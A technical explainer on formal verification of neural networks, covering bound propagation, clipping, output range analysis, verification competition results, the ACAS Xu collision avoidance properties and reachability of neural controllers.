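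Splitting ReLUs always ends because the number of cases is finite, but splitting inputs may never end if a property holds without any margin. Suppose a verifier tries to prove that y2 never exceeds y1 by computing a separate interval for each output. On inputs from 0.5 to 0.6, it finds that both outputs range from 0.5 to 0.6, so it can't rule out that y2 is larger. The same happens on every shorter interval of positive inputs, so further splitting can't complete the proof.

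Ordinary bound propagation can't use the condition that a ReLU split adds. Suppose we fix the first ReLU of the small network as active, so x ≥ 0. Every point in B has y1 − y2 ≥ 0.8, and y1 − y2 = 2·h2, so we can rule out B by showing that 2·h2 < 0.8. The upper line for h2 gives 2·h2 ≤ 1 − x. Ordinary bound propagation still maximizes 1 − x over the original interval [−1, 1], which gives a bound of 2.

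*Closing the Loop* explains how the β-CROWN method uses the new condition. It adds a multiple of the condition to the bound and adjusts the multiplier. Since x is not negative in this case,

2·h2 ≤ 1 − x + βx for every β ≥ 0.

With β = 1, the x terms cancel and the bound falls from 2 to 1, which is still above 0.8. The upper line for h2 assumes that p2 can be as high as 1, although p2 = −x can't be positive when x ≥ 0. The verifier could also split the second ReLU, but updating the range of p2 would be simpler here.

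### Clipping the search region

In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) developed a way to make such updates with little computation. They note that existing verifiers usually compute the bounds for hidden nodes once, at the start, because recomputing them after every split takes too long. Their method makes two uses of linear conditions that the search already produces.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs. For each condition and each input, it sets the other inputs to the values that allow this one the widest range, then solves for its new limit. In the example, the condition x ≥ 0 cuts the input interval to [0, 1]. Reevaluating the stored bounds on this smaller interval shows that p2 is at most 0, so h2 = 0 and the case is settled without a second split. On one network with three hidden layers, reevaluating the stored bounds took 0.3 seconds per part, while fully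 recomputing them took 10 seconds.

Complete clipping doesn't change the input box. It uses the conditions to tighten the bounds of individual nodes, which can achieve more than relaxed clipping. For example, two inputs might each lie between −1 and 1, with the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Each input can still take every value in its range, so relaxed clipping can't shrink the box, but complete clipping lowers the upper bound of a node that computes x₁ + x₂ from 2 to 0.

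With a single condition, complete clipping only has to optimize one multiplier, like the β above. The bound is a piecewise linear function of this multiplier, so the method finds the exact optimum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that a round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, against 2.47 seconds with the linear programming solver Gurobi, even when they limited Gurobi to ten iterations.

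A verifier that splits inputs can use the output bounds to exclude inputs for which the property is already proven. For the small network, CROWN with a = 1 gave y2 ≤ 0.5 + 1.5x. This bound exceeds the limit of 1.5 at x = 1, but it proves the limit for every x up to 2/3. Existing verifiers discard this partial result and split the whole interval. Clipping keeps only the inputs from 2/3 to 1. Both ReLUs have a fixed state there, so the bound becomes y2 = x ≤ 1 and the verifier proves the limit without a split.

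Which inputs the verifier can discard depends on whether the output box is unsafe or safe. An output in an unsafe box meets all the box's limits at once, so the verifier can discard any input whose output provably misses one. With a safe box, breaking a single limit is enough to put the output outside, so the verifier can discard an input only if the bounds prove that its output meets every limit. If the verifier checks these limits one at a time, it must clip the inputs separately for each check.

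The table shows results from Zhou and colleagues on three competition benchmarks where verifiers split inputs. One consists of the ACAS Xu networks, "lsnc" concerns the stability of neural network controllers, and "nn4sys" contains networks for computer-system tasks such as database lookups. "Parts" is the number of subproblems in millions, and the times are totals over all the properties the verifier proved.

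| Method | ACAS Xu: parts | ACAS Xu: time | lsnc: parts | lsnc: time | nn4sys: parts | nn4sys: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 7.2 | 281 s | 142.3 | 115 s | 4.4 | 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 2.6 | 150 s | 66.4 | 98 s | 2.3 | 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 1.5 | 169 s | 5.3 | 84 s | 2.1 | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always produced the fewest parts, but it was the fastest method only on lsnc. On nn4sys it took almost twice as long as no clipping at all, because each part took much more work. Both kinds of clipping proved only one more property than no clipping on ACAS Xu, and no more on the other two.

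The gains were larger on harder problems. On the hardest of three further control tasks, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, while the other two versions did not finish within the three-day limit. Clipping also helped on image networks, where verifiers split ReLUs. When Zhou and colleagues added clipping to the strongest existing version of the verifier, the number of proofs on a benchmark of 200 CIFAR-100 pictures rose from 121 to 131.

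### Computing the interval hull

The methods so far check limits that someone has already chosen. Output range analysis computes the interval hull itself, up to a tolerance δ. The program Sherlock, by Dutta and colleagues, finds the maximum by alternating between a fast local search and an exact one:

1. Choose an input and move it in the direction that increases the output, until this no longer helps. Let u be the output there.
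2. Ask a mixed-integer solver whether any input gives an output of at least u + δ.
3. If there is one, return to step 1 from that input. If not, report u + δ as the upper bound.

Each local step uses a linear program to find the highest output on the region where every ReLU keeps its current state. For y1 in the small network with δ = 0.1, a search that starts at x = 0.3 moves directly to x = 1, where y1 = 1. The solver finds no input with y1 ≥ 1.1, so the upper bound is 1.1. Repeating this for the other three bounds gives the box [−0.1, 1.1] × [−1.1, 1.1], which lies inside S and exceeds the hull by 0.1 on each side.

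The procedure always ends, because u rises by at least δ each time the solver finds a better input. But step 2 is a query of the form "output at least c", which is NP-hard to decide. The procedure uses local search to keep the number of these queries low.

In 2017, Sherlock found the output range of a controller with two hidden layers, of 300 and 200 neurons, to within 0.001. Random networks were harder. Of 100 networks with ten inputs and five hidden layers of 50 neurons each, it solved 99, each within 20 minutes, when about 5% of the weights were nonzero, but none when half were nonzero.

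In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) reduce the work by first building a smaller network whose weights are intervals. This network's output range contains the original's, so it is still a valid outer bound. A smaller network is faster to analyse but gives a wider range.

### Reusing work between queries

Checking a safe box over m outputs takes up to 2m queries about the same network, and most verifiers start each one from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends the verifier Marabou to carry information from one query to the next.

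The information consists of conflicts, which are impossible combinations of ReLU states. NeuralSAT also records these within a single query. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a conflict remains valid in a later query if that query allows no inputs or outputs that the earlier one excluded. Any solution of the later query would then also solve the earlier one, so a combination that has no solution in the earlier query has none in the later one.

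The 2m queries of a box don't meet this condition, because each covers the outputs beyond a different face. Suppose y2 has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5 in the small network. From the query y2 > 0.5, the verifier derives the conflict that the first ReLU can't be inactive, since y2 = x would then be negative. But the first ReLU is inactive in every solution of the query y2 < −0.5. If the verifier reused the conflict there, it would answer UNSAT and miss a real violation.

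A solver could avoid this problem by first running briefly on the combined query, "the output is outside the box". Each of the 2m queries allows only some of the outputs that the combined query allows, so conflicts from this run are valid in all of them. Output range analysis meets the condition without this step because each successive query requires a higher output, so conflicts from "y1 ≥ 0.5" remain valid for "y1 ≥ 0.8".

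We don't know how much time a box would save, because the three experiments by Elsaleh and colleagues varied only the inputs. The first looked for the largest perturbation that leaves the classification of a handwritten digit unchanged. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of digits solved from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The second used 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system that Marabou could solve only by splitting the inputs. Each part inherited the conflicts of the problem it came from, and the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. The third looked for small sets of pixels that determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. With reuse, the final sets were hardly smaller, averaging 844 pixels instead of 849, but the search reached small sets sooner.

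### What the leading tools combine

The strongest verifiers use several of these methods together. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, runs backward bound propagation with adjustable slopes on graphics processors and embeds it in branch and bound. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove false solutions from the relaxation, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Kaulen and colleagues list Clip-and-Verify as the main addition to α,β-CROWN in 2025.

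Other leading tools start from different bounds. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes. CORA splits inputs and ReLUs at the same time, and it also encloses the inputs that might be unsafe and shrinks this enclosure step by step, much as clipping does. NeuralSAT combines learned conflicts with bounds from an approximation of the network. NNV first looks for a counterexample by simulation, then tries increasingly precise star sets until one proves the property or time runs out.

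Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, implements nearly all of these methods: bound propagation with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 2026 competition also included a simple tool, SuperSimple, to show how far basic methods go. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN first with fixed slopes and then with adjustable ones, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It finished ninth of 13 even though it never splits a problem.

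## What was proved about the collision avoidance networks?

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems designed to improve on TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft must carry today. It advises left or right turns but no climbs or descents. The best-known results in neural network verification concern 45 prototype networks that reproduce its advice.

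### A table of two gigabytes

The designers of ACAS X model encounters as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of decisions made with uncertain information. From this model, a computer works out which action best reduces the risk of collision without too many unnecessary alerts, so the designers do not write alerting rules by hand. For ACAS Xu, the result is a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advice.

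Katz and colleagues report that this table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table, and later replaced it with 45 smaller networks that produce an answer faster. Together, the 45 networks take less than 3 MB. Each has about 13,300 weights and biases, so at four bytes per number the total is about 2.4 MB. According to Kuper and colleagues, the developers chose many small networks because of hardware constraints, but this also made verification easier.

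These networks are an early prototype. When Katz and colleagues wrote about them in 2017, work on ACAS Xu itself still centred on the table. The networks sometimes performed better than the table because they vary continuously between the situations it lists, but this also makes them harder to certify. Earlier certification work had run a collision avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault at an untested input.

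### Seven measurements and five scores

ACAS Xu uses seven quantities. Five of them are inputs to a network:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the own aircraft, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading, in radians
- v_own, the own aircraft's speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

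Angles run counterclockwise from −π to π, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. If ψ is 0, the two aircraft fly in the same direction, and if ψ is close to π or −π, they fly in opposite directions.

The other two quantities determine which network to use. They are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and τ, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, for which the developers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network.

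Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and five outputs, one score per advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). COC means that no turn is needed, a weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn changes it by 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. If the scores for COC, WL, WR, SL and SR are 12, 10, 15, 9 and 20, the advisory is strong left.

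### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In the table, each network's label gives the previous advisory and τ. Inputs without a stated range can take any value. The last column describes the outputs that would violate the property.

| No. | Meaning | Networks | Input ranges | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the COC score is at most 1,500 | all 45 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC > 1,500 |
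| 2 | In the same situation, COC never has the highest score | the 36 whose previous advisory is a turn | as for 1 | COC is at least as high as all four others |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not COC | 42 (all except COC with τ = 60, 80 or 100) | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800; θ from −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC is at least as low as all four others |
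| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly, the advisory is not COC | the same 42 | ρ and θ as for 3; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int from 700 to 800 | as for 3 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | COC, τ = 0 | ρ from 250 to 400; θ from 0.2 to 0.4; ψ from −π to −π + 0.005; v_own from 100 to 400; v_int from 0 to 400 | any other score is below SR |
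| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is COC | COC, τ = 0 | ρ from 12,000 to 62,000; θ from 0.7 to π or from −π to −0.7; ψ as for 5; v_own from 100 to 1,200; v_int from 0 to 1,200 | any other score is below COC |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | COC, τ = 100 | ρ from 0 to 60,760; all angles; speeds as for 6 | SL is at least as low as all others, or SR is |
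| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the advisory is COC or weak left | WL, τ = 100 | ρ as for 7; θ from −π to −0.75π; ψ from −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | WR, SL or SR is below both COC and WL |
| 9 | A nearby intruder changes the advisory from weak right to strong left | WR, τ = 5 | ρ from 2,000 to 7,000; θ from −0.4 to −0.14; ψ from −π to −π + 0.01; v_own from 100 to 150; v_int from 0 to 150 | any other score is below SL |
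| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is COC | SL, τ = 20 | ρ from 36,000 to 60,760; θ from 0.7 to π; ψ as for 9; v_own from 900 to 1,200; v_int from 600 to 1,200 | any other score is below COC |

The input ranges are often much narrower than the verbal descriptions suggest. Property 6 covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.005 radians (about 0.3 degrees) of exactly opposite, although its description reads like a general statement about distant intruders. Property 4 fixes ψ at exactly 0, so a proof of it does not cover an intruder whose heading differs by a thousandth of a radian.

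The way angles are represented causes another gap. Headings of 3.13 and −3.13 radians are only about 0.02 radians apart in the air but at opposite ends of the network's input range. Property 3 requires ψ to be at least 3.10, so it covers approaching intruders on one side of the exact head-on course but not their mirror images on the other.

### Comparisons as boxes

Only property 1 is a box constraint on the network's own outputs. The other nine compare scores, so they need the added linear layer that turns comparisons into boxes.

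For property 3, this layer computes four differences:

COC − WL, COC − WR, COC − SL, COC − SR.

COC has the lowest score, possibly in a tie, exactly when all four differences are at most 0. These four upper limits define an unsafe box. For the example scores above, the differences are 2, −3, 3 and −8. Two are positive, so the output is outside the box and COC does not have the lowest score.

The verifier has to consider these four limits together, since SL may beat COC for some inputs and SR may beat COC for others. Property 4 has the same unsafe box. Property 2 has the opposite box, where all four differences are at least 0.

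Property 5 can be written as a safe box in which the differences SR − COC, SR − WL, SR − WR and SR − SL must all be at most 0. The verifier can check each difference with a separate query. Properties 9 and 10 work the same way. Property 6 does too, but its input set consists of two separate ranges of θ, so it needs eight simple queries instead of four.

Property 7 has two unsafe boxes, one for each strong turn. Property 8 has three, one for each advisory that the network must not give. The box for weak right, for instance, contains the outputs for which WR − COC and WR − WL are both negative.

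### Property 1 in the network's units

Before running a network, the user converts each input from feet or radians by subtracting one constant and dividing by another. Both constants come with the network files. The table shows this conversion for property 1, using the upper limits for distance and speed from property 7.

| Input | Physical range | Subtract | Divide by | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
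| ρ | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 0.6 to 0.67986 |
| θ | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| ψ | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 1,145 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 0 to 60 | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to −0.45 |

The scaling explains the odd distance of 55,947.691 feet, which corresponds to exactly 0.6 in the network's units.

The scores have a scale of their own. To convert a score, subtract 7.518884 and divide by 373.94992. The limit of 1,500 becomes

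(1,500 − 7.518884) / 373.94992 ≈ 3.9911.

The conversion uses the same two constants for all five scores, so it never changes which score is lowest. The outputs therefore don't need to be converted for the other nine properties.

In VNN-LIB 1.0, the query for property 1 is:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.67986))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (>= X_2 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
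(assert (>= X_3 0.45))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_4 -0.45))

; the COC score is too high
(assert (>= Y_0 3.9911))
```

Rounding raises the upper limit on distance and lowers the limit on the score to about 1,499.99 in the original units. Both changes can only add solutions, so an UNSAT result still proves the original property.

If the solver returns SAT, its solution is in scaled units too. For example, a solution of (0.65, 0.1, −0.2, 0.47, −0.48) would describe an intruder 58,961 feet away and 36 degrees to the left, with a relative heading of −72 degrees. The own aircraft would be flying at 1,167 feet per second and the intruder at 24.

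If someone forgot to convert the limit, the last line would require a scaled score of at least 1,500, which corresponds to about 561,000 in the original units. The solver would almost certainly return UNSAT, which would wrongly appear to prove property 1.

When the query is correct, an UNSAT result proves only that the COC score never exceeds 1,500 in this region for one of the 45 networks. It doesn't prove that the network advises COC there, since another score could be lower. The region contains only the highest 8% of distances, the highest 5% of own-aircraft speeds and the lowest 5% of intruder speeds, or about one five-thousandth of the input range in property 7. The own aircraft flies at more than 1,250 km/h in this region, faster than sound at sea level, while the intruder flies at no more than 66 km/h.

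### The results in 2017

Katz and colleagues checked the properties with Reluplex, the solver that delays splitting ReLUs into cases. The times below are totals over the networks in each row.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | proved | 394,517 s (4.6 days) | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 | timeout | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | proved | 463 s (8 minutes) | 88,388 |
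| 2 | 35 | violated | 82,419 s (23 hours) | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 | proved | 28,156 s (8 hours) | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | proved | 12,475 s (3.5 hours) | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | proved | 19,355 s (5 hours) | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | proved | 180,288 s (50 hours) | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8 | 1 | violated | 40,102 s (11 hours) | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | proved | 99,634 s (28 hours) | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | proved | 19,944 s (5.5 hours) | 88,520 |

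Of the 171 combinations of a property and a network, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 open. Property 1 has a simple output condition, but a proof took 2.7 hours per network on average. The average was 11 minutes for property 3, which compares five scores but covers a much smaller range of distances and angles. Reluplex could not resolve property 7, which covers every distance and angle.

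The solver never came close to splitting all 300 ReLUs. Its deepest chain of nested splits was 69, for property 8.

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may advise it again even when the intruder is far away. This explains why COC does not always get the best score, but it is less clear why COC should score worse than all four turns, including those in the opposite direction to the previous one. The verifier's result was correct, and people later decided that the property had been too strict.

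The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the solver found an input for which the network's advisory disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network. Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proof about the network would have to be repeated.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrarily chosen inputs, letting each coordinate change by at most δ. At one input, the solver found a change within δ = 0.05 that altered the advisory, but proved that no change within δ = 0.025 did. At another, it proved that the advisory stayed the same for δ = 0.1. That proof took four hours, while the one for δ = 0.01 at the same input took six seconds. δ is presumably in scaled units, since a single number would not otherwise make sense for both feet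 and radians. In that case, 0.1 corresponds to about 6,000 feet and 36 degrees.

### The same networks today

The annual verification competition still uses the ten properties, but it checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. It checks the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Tools have 116 seconds to solve each problem. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186 in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues report the 2025 results.

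| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | – | 186 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 |
| NNV | 110 | 177 |
| SuperSimple | – | 92 |

SuperSimple settles about half of the problems without splitting any of them. In 2026, NeuralSAT and nnenum proved everything that can be proved, but each missed three counterexamples.

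Verification has become much faster. Reluplex needed almost nine days for its 130 proofs. In the clipping experiments described earlier, α,β-CROWN took 281 seconds for all its ACAS Xu proofs together, even without clipping. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, but nnenum runs without one and still proved the property in each of the first ten problems in the 2026 results in between 1 and 4 seconds.

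The three tools that solved every problem in 2026 agree on 139 proofs and 47 violations, but the violations are not necessarily all safety faults. If the answers from 2017 are correct, 35 of them are the failures of property 2 that Katz and colleagues accepted, and one is a violation of property 8. The other 11 come from the 5 problems that Reluplex left open and the 15 that the competition added. Six of those 15 apply properties 3 and 4 to the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. These networks cover cases where the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute and the previous advisory was COC, so COC may well be the right advice.

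The original benchmark is now of little use as a test of speed, and researchers have begun to build harder problems from the same networks. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that can be either active or inactive on the input set. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to verify. The 2026 ReluSplitter benchmark had 120 problems, some built from ACAS Xu networks, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all.

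Two other benchmarks new in 2026 use ACAS Xu networks for properties that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express directly. The first has 50 properties about pairs of networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of them and refuted the other 4. The second has 50 properties about monotonicity, all of which are false.

### Finding regions automatically

Katz and colleagues chose the input ranges of the ten properties by hand. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) instead derives regions from data. It starts with inputs whose correct advisory is known and groups nearby inputs using k-means, a standard clustering method. It keeps dividing any group whose inputs have different correct advisories until all the inputs in each group share the same one. Each group then defines a region with a centre and a radius.

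Within a region, the network should always give the same advisory. The verifier checks each wrong advisory separately. For a region where COC is correct, it checks whether weak left can have the lowest score, and does the same for each of the other three turns. A region can therefore be safe against some wrong advisories but not others. This is useful when some mistakes matter more than others. In a driving system, for example, mistaking a green light for a yellow one may be tolerable, but mistaking a red light for a green one is not.

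On an ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues found several regions that were completely safe, others that were safe only against particular advisories, and some counterexamples. The method assumes that the correct advisory is the same throughout a region because it is the same at the known inputs, and no verifier can check this assumption. The correct advisory may change near the edge of a region, so a counterexample there is not necessarily a fault.

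### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of these results concerns a single advisory at a single moment. ACAS Xu is meant to keep aircraft apart, and a correct advisory may come too late to do that.

Property 3, for example, covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. Even if the own aircraft starts a strong turn at once, its heading changes by less than 3 degrees in that time and it moves about 22 feet to the side, less than the wingspan of a typical light aircraft. The proof shows that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" here. It doesn't show that the turn would prevent a collision, or even that the turn is in the better direction, because any of the four turns satisfies the property.

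In property 4, the own aircraft is catching up with a slower one ahead. It has 3 to 9 seconds before they meet, so a turn has more effect, but whether the turn is enough still depends on the advisories that follow.

A proof about a whole encounter has to cover the loop between the network and the aircraft. An advisory changes the aircraft's path, which changes the next inputs. It also becomes the "previous advisory", which helps determine which of the 45 networks gives the next one. The proof therefore needs a model of how both aircraft move, how often the system updates its advice, how quickly the own aircraft responds and how accurate the sensors are. It must also cover the rule that selects the network, which none of the ten properties covers.

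Katz and colleagues left this for future work. They suggested combining their method with earlier research on the lookup table version of ACAS X, which had looked for regions where no collision can occur.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that encounters end safely under advisories from networks inspired by ACAS X, given limits on how the aircraft may move. They used two verifiers, Reluplex and the later ReluVal, to bound the networks' outputs, then calculated every way an encounter could develop under the resulting advisories. When they relaxed the limits on the aircraft's motion, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

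The original prototype did worse. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, rounded the state of an encounter to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to see whether an encounter could lead to one. They favoured the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the own aircraft followed every advisory instantly and exactly, and the intruder only flew straight. When the proof failed, they made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also steered the aircraft into a collision. Reluplex had proved properties 3 and 4 for these same networks.

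## Why are output ranges checked in practice, and what do they leave out?

Most of the ACAS Xu properties compare scores, because those networks choose among five advisories. Many other networks output a quantity, such as a distance, a time or a position in a file. For these, the natural requirement is that the output stay within a certain range whenever the inputs lie in a given set.

### Outputs that measure something

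Kaulen and colleagues describe three competition benchmarks of this kind. Urban (2025) works through a fourth case on a toy network in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*.

| Output | Network | Input set | Required range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining useful life of an aircraft component | 3 convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | ranges for 400 to 800 values from a time window of sensor data | the lifetimes expected for such data |
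| Position of an entry in a database index | 2 fully connected networks | an interval of inputs | the corresponding interval of positions |
| Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | an image generator joined to a network that judges the image, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters | small ranges for the requested distance and four noise values | a slightly wider range with the same centre as the requested distances |
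| Braking distance of a landing aircraft | 12 ReLUs in four layers | weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope, each scaled to [−1, 1] | less than the runway length of 2,500 |

Collins Aerospace proposed the first benchmark, in which a network estimates how many more flights a part will last. Airlines could use such estimates to service parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals, and pilots could use them in flight. An estimate that is far too high might keep a worn part in service. Checking that estimates stay within a range rules out such errors but shows little about their accuracy. If the required range were 100 to 200 flights, a network that always answered 150 would pass.

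The database benchmark, NN4Sys, comes closer to full correctness because the database already contains every entry and its position. The designers can therefore pair each input interval with its correct positions. Narrower intervals reduce the error that a proof allows. The original index is a tree of several networks, where the first one selects which network runs next. This selection step was hard for verifiers to handle, so the designers trained a single larger network instead, and a proof covers only that replacement.

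In the image benchmark, cGAN, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at the requested distance, and the second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property is that the estimate matches the requested distance. If the generator drew the vehicle too far away and the second network underestimated the distance by the same amount, the property would still hold.

### Braking distance

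Urban's network supports a runway overrun warning. It recommends landing if the predicted braking distance is shorter than the runway, and going around otherwise. The table gives four methods' bounds on the predicted distance, converted from the difference between the network's two outputs.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 5,586 |
| Symbolic propagation | 0 | 5,586 |
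| DeepPoly | −2,036 | 3,212 |
| Symbolic propagation and DeepPoly combined | 0 | 2,165 |

Symbolic propagation stores a formula for each node in terms of earlier nodes, but starts a new formula at every ReLU that could be active or inactive. DeepPoly bounds each ReLU with an upper and a lower line, much as CROWN does. The combined method compares the ranges from both at every node and keeps the tighter limits, so each layer starts from better bounds. Only the combination proves that the distance stays below 2,500. Running the two methods separately and keeping the better result would give an upper bound of 3,212.

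*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes an industrial problem at Airbus. Engineers have a reference model of braking that the authorities accept, but it needs too much memory and computing time to run on board. A small network can replace it, but the network must never predict a shorter distance than the reference model, because an underestimate may put the aircraft off the end of the runway, while an overestimate may only cause an unnecessary go-around.

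This requirement compares two functions, but it can be turned into output ranges by dividing the input space into small boxes. Braking distance increases with speed. If it also rises or falls consistently with each of the other inputs, the reference model's largest value in each box is at a known corner. The network is safe on that box if its output is at least this value, which is a single lower limit. The reference model has to be evaluated only at these corners.

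Guaranteeing over-estimation reduces accuracy. Ducoffe reports that, on an industrial data set, a network with ordinary training had a root-mean-square error of 3.3, while one with guaranteed over-estimation had an error of 445.7. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) describes the effect for an aircraft system that acts only when a predicted value is below a threshold. With the over-estimating network, the system acts less often, but only when it is safe to do so.

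Ducoffe also describes a less demanding method that does not guarantee the result for every input. Networks trained in the ordinary way underestimated the braking distance in more than half of the test cases. Adding a constant to every prediction, and training the network to account for it, reduced the probability of an underestimate to at most 0.0004. This figure applies to inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution, so it is meaningful only if that distribution resembles real landings.

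### When the output changes the next input

In any control loop, as in a collision avoidance encounter, the network's output affects its next input, so a range for the acceleration command is not enough to prove that a car keeps its distance. The analysis starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's command for those states. It then uses both in a model of the physical system, called the plant, to compute the possible states one control step later, and repeats from there. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for collision avoidance followed this pattern.

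Small errors can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose that the second output of the small network, y2 = x, controls a system with state x. At each step, the plant adds the command −0.5·y2 to the state, which moves the state halfway towards zero. If x starts between −1 and 1, the exact range of the command is −0.5 to 0.5, but adding the two ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true states are within ±0.001.

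The bounds on the network were exact for the states it received. The error comes from combining every state with every command, including pairs that never occur together. If the analysis instead passes on the formula "command = −0.5x", the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x and the range shrinks as it should. Tools for control loops therefore keep track of how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds with polynomial models of the plant, and CORA uses a generalised form of zonotope.

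Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 control benchmarks. In one of them, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that follows another. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and brakes suddenly, with a commanded acceleration of −2. At the start, the following car drives at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the lead car at 32 to 32.2. The network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the distance must be at least

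10 + 1.4 · (speed of the following car).

All four tools prove this in at most 3.2 seconds. The limit depends on the state, but adding a linear output turns it into a range, just as adding a layer turns score comparisons into boxes.

A following car could satisfy this property without braking. By the benchmark's equations, the lead car travels about 21 metres less in five seconds than it would at constant speed. A following car that held its speed would be about 67 metres behind in the worst case, more than the required 52, and would come too close only after about 6.6 seconds. The proof shows that the network never accelerates into danger during the five seconds, but not that it brakes when it has to.

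The table shows results for some of the benchmarks. A dash means that the report gives no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | violated, 0.03 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | unknown |
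| Robot navigation, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The quadrotor must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. CROWN-Reach proved this by dividing the initial states into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when each initial range was a hundredth of its original width.

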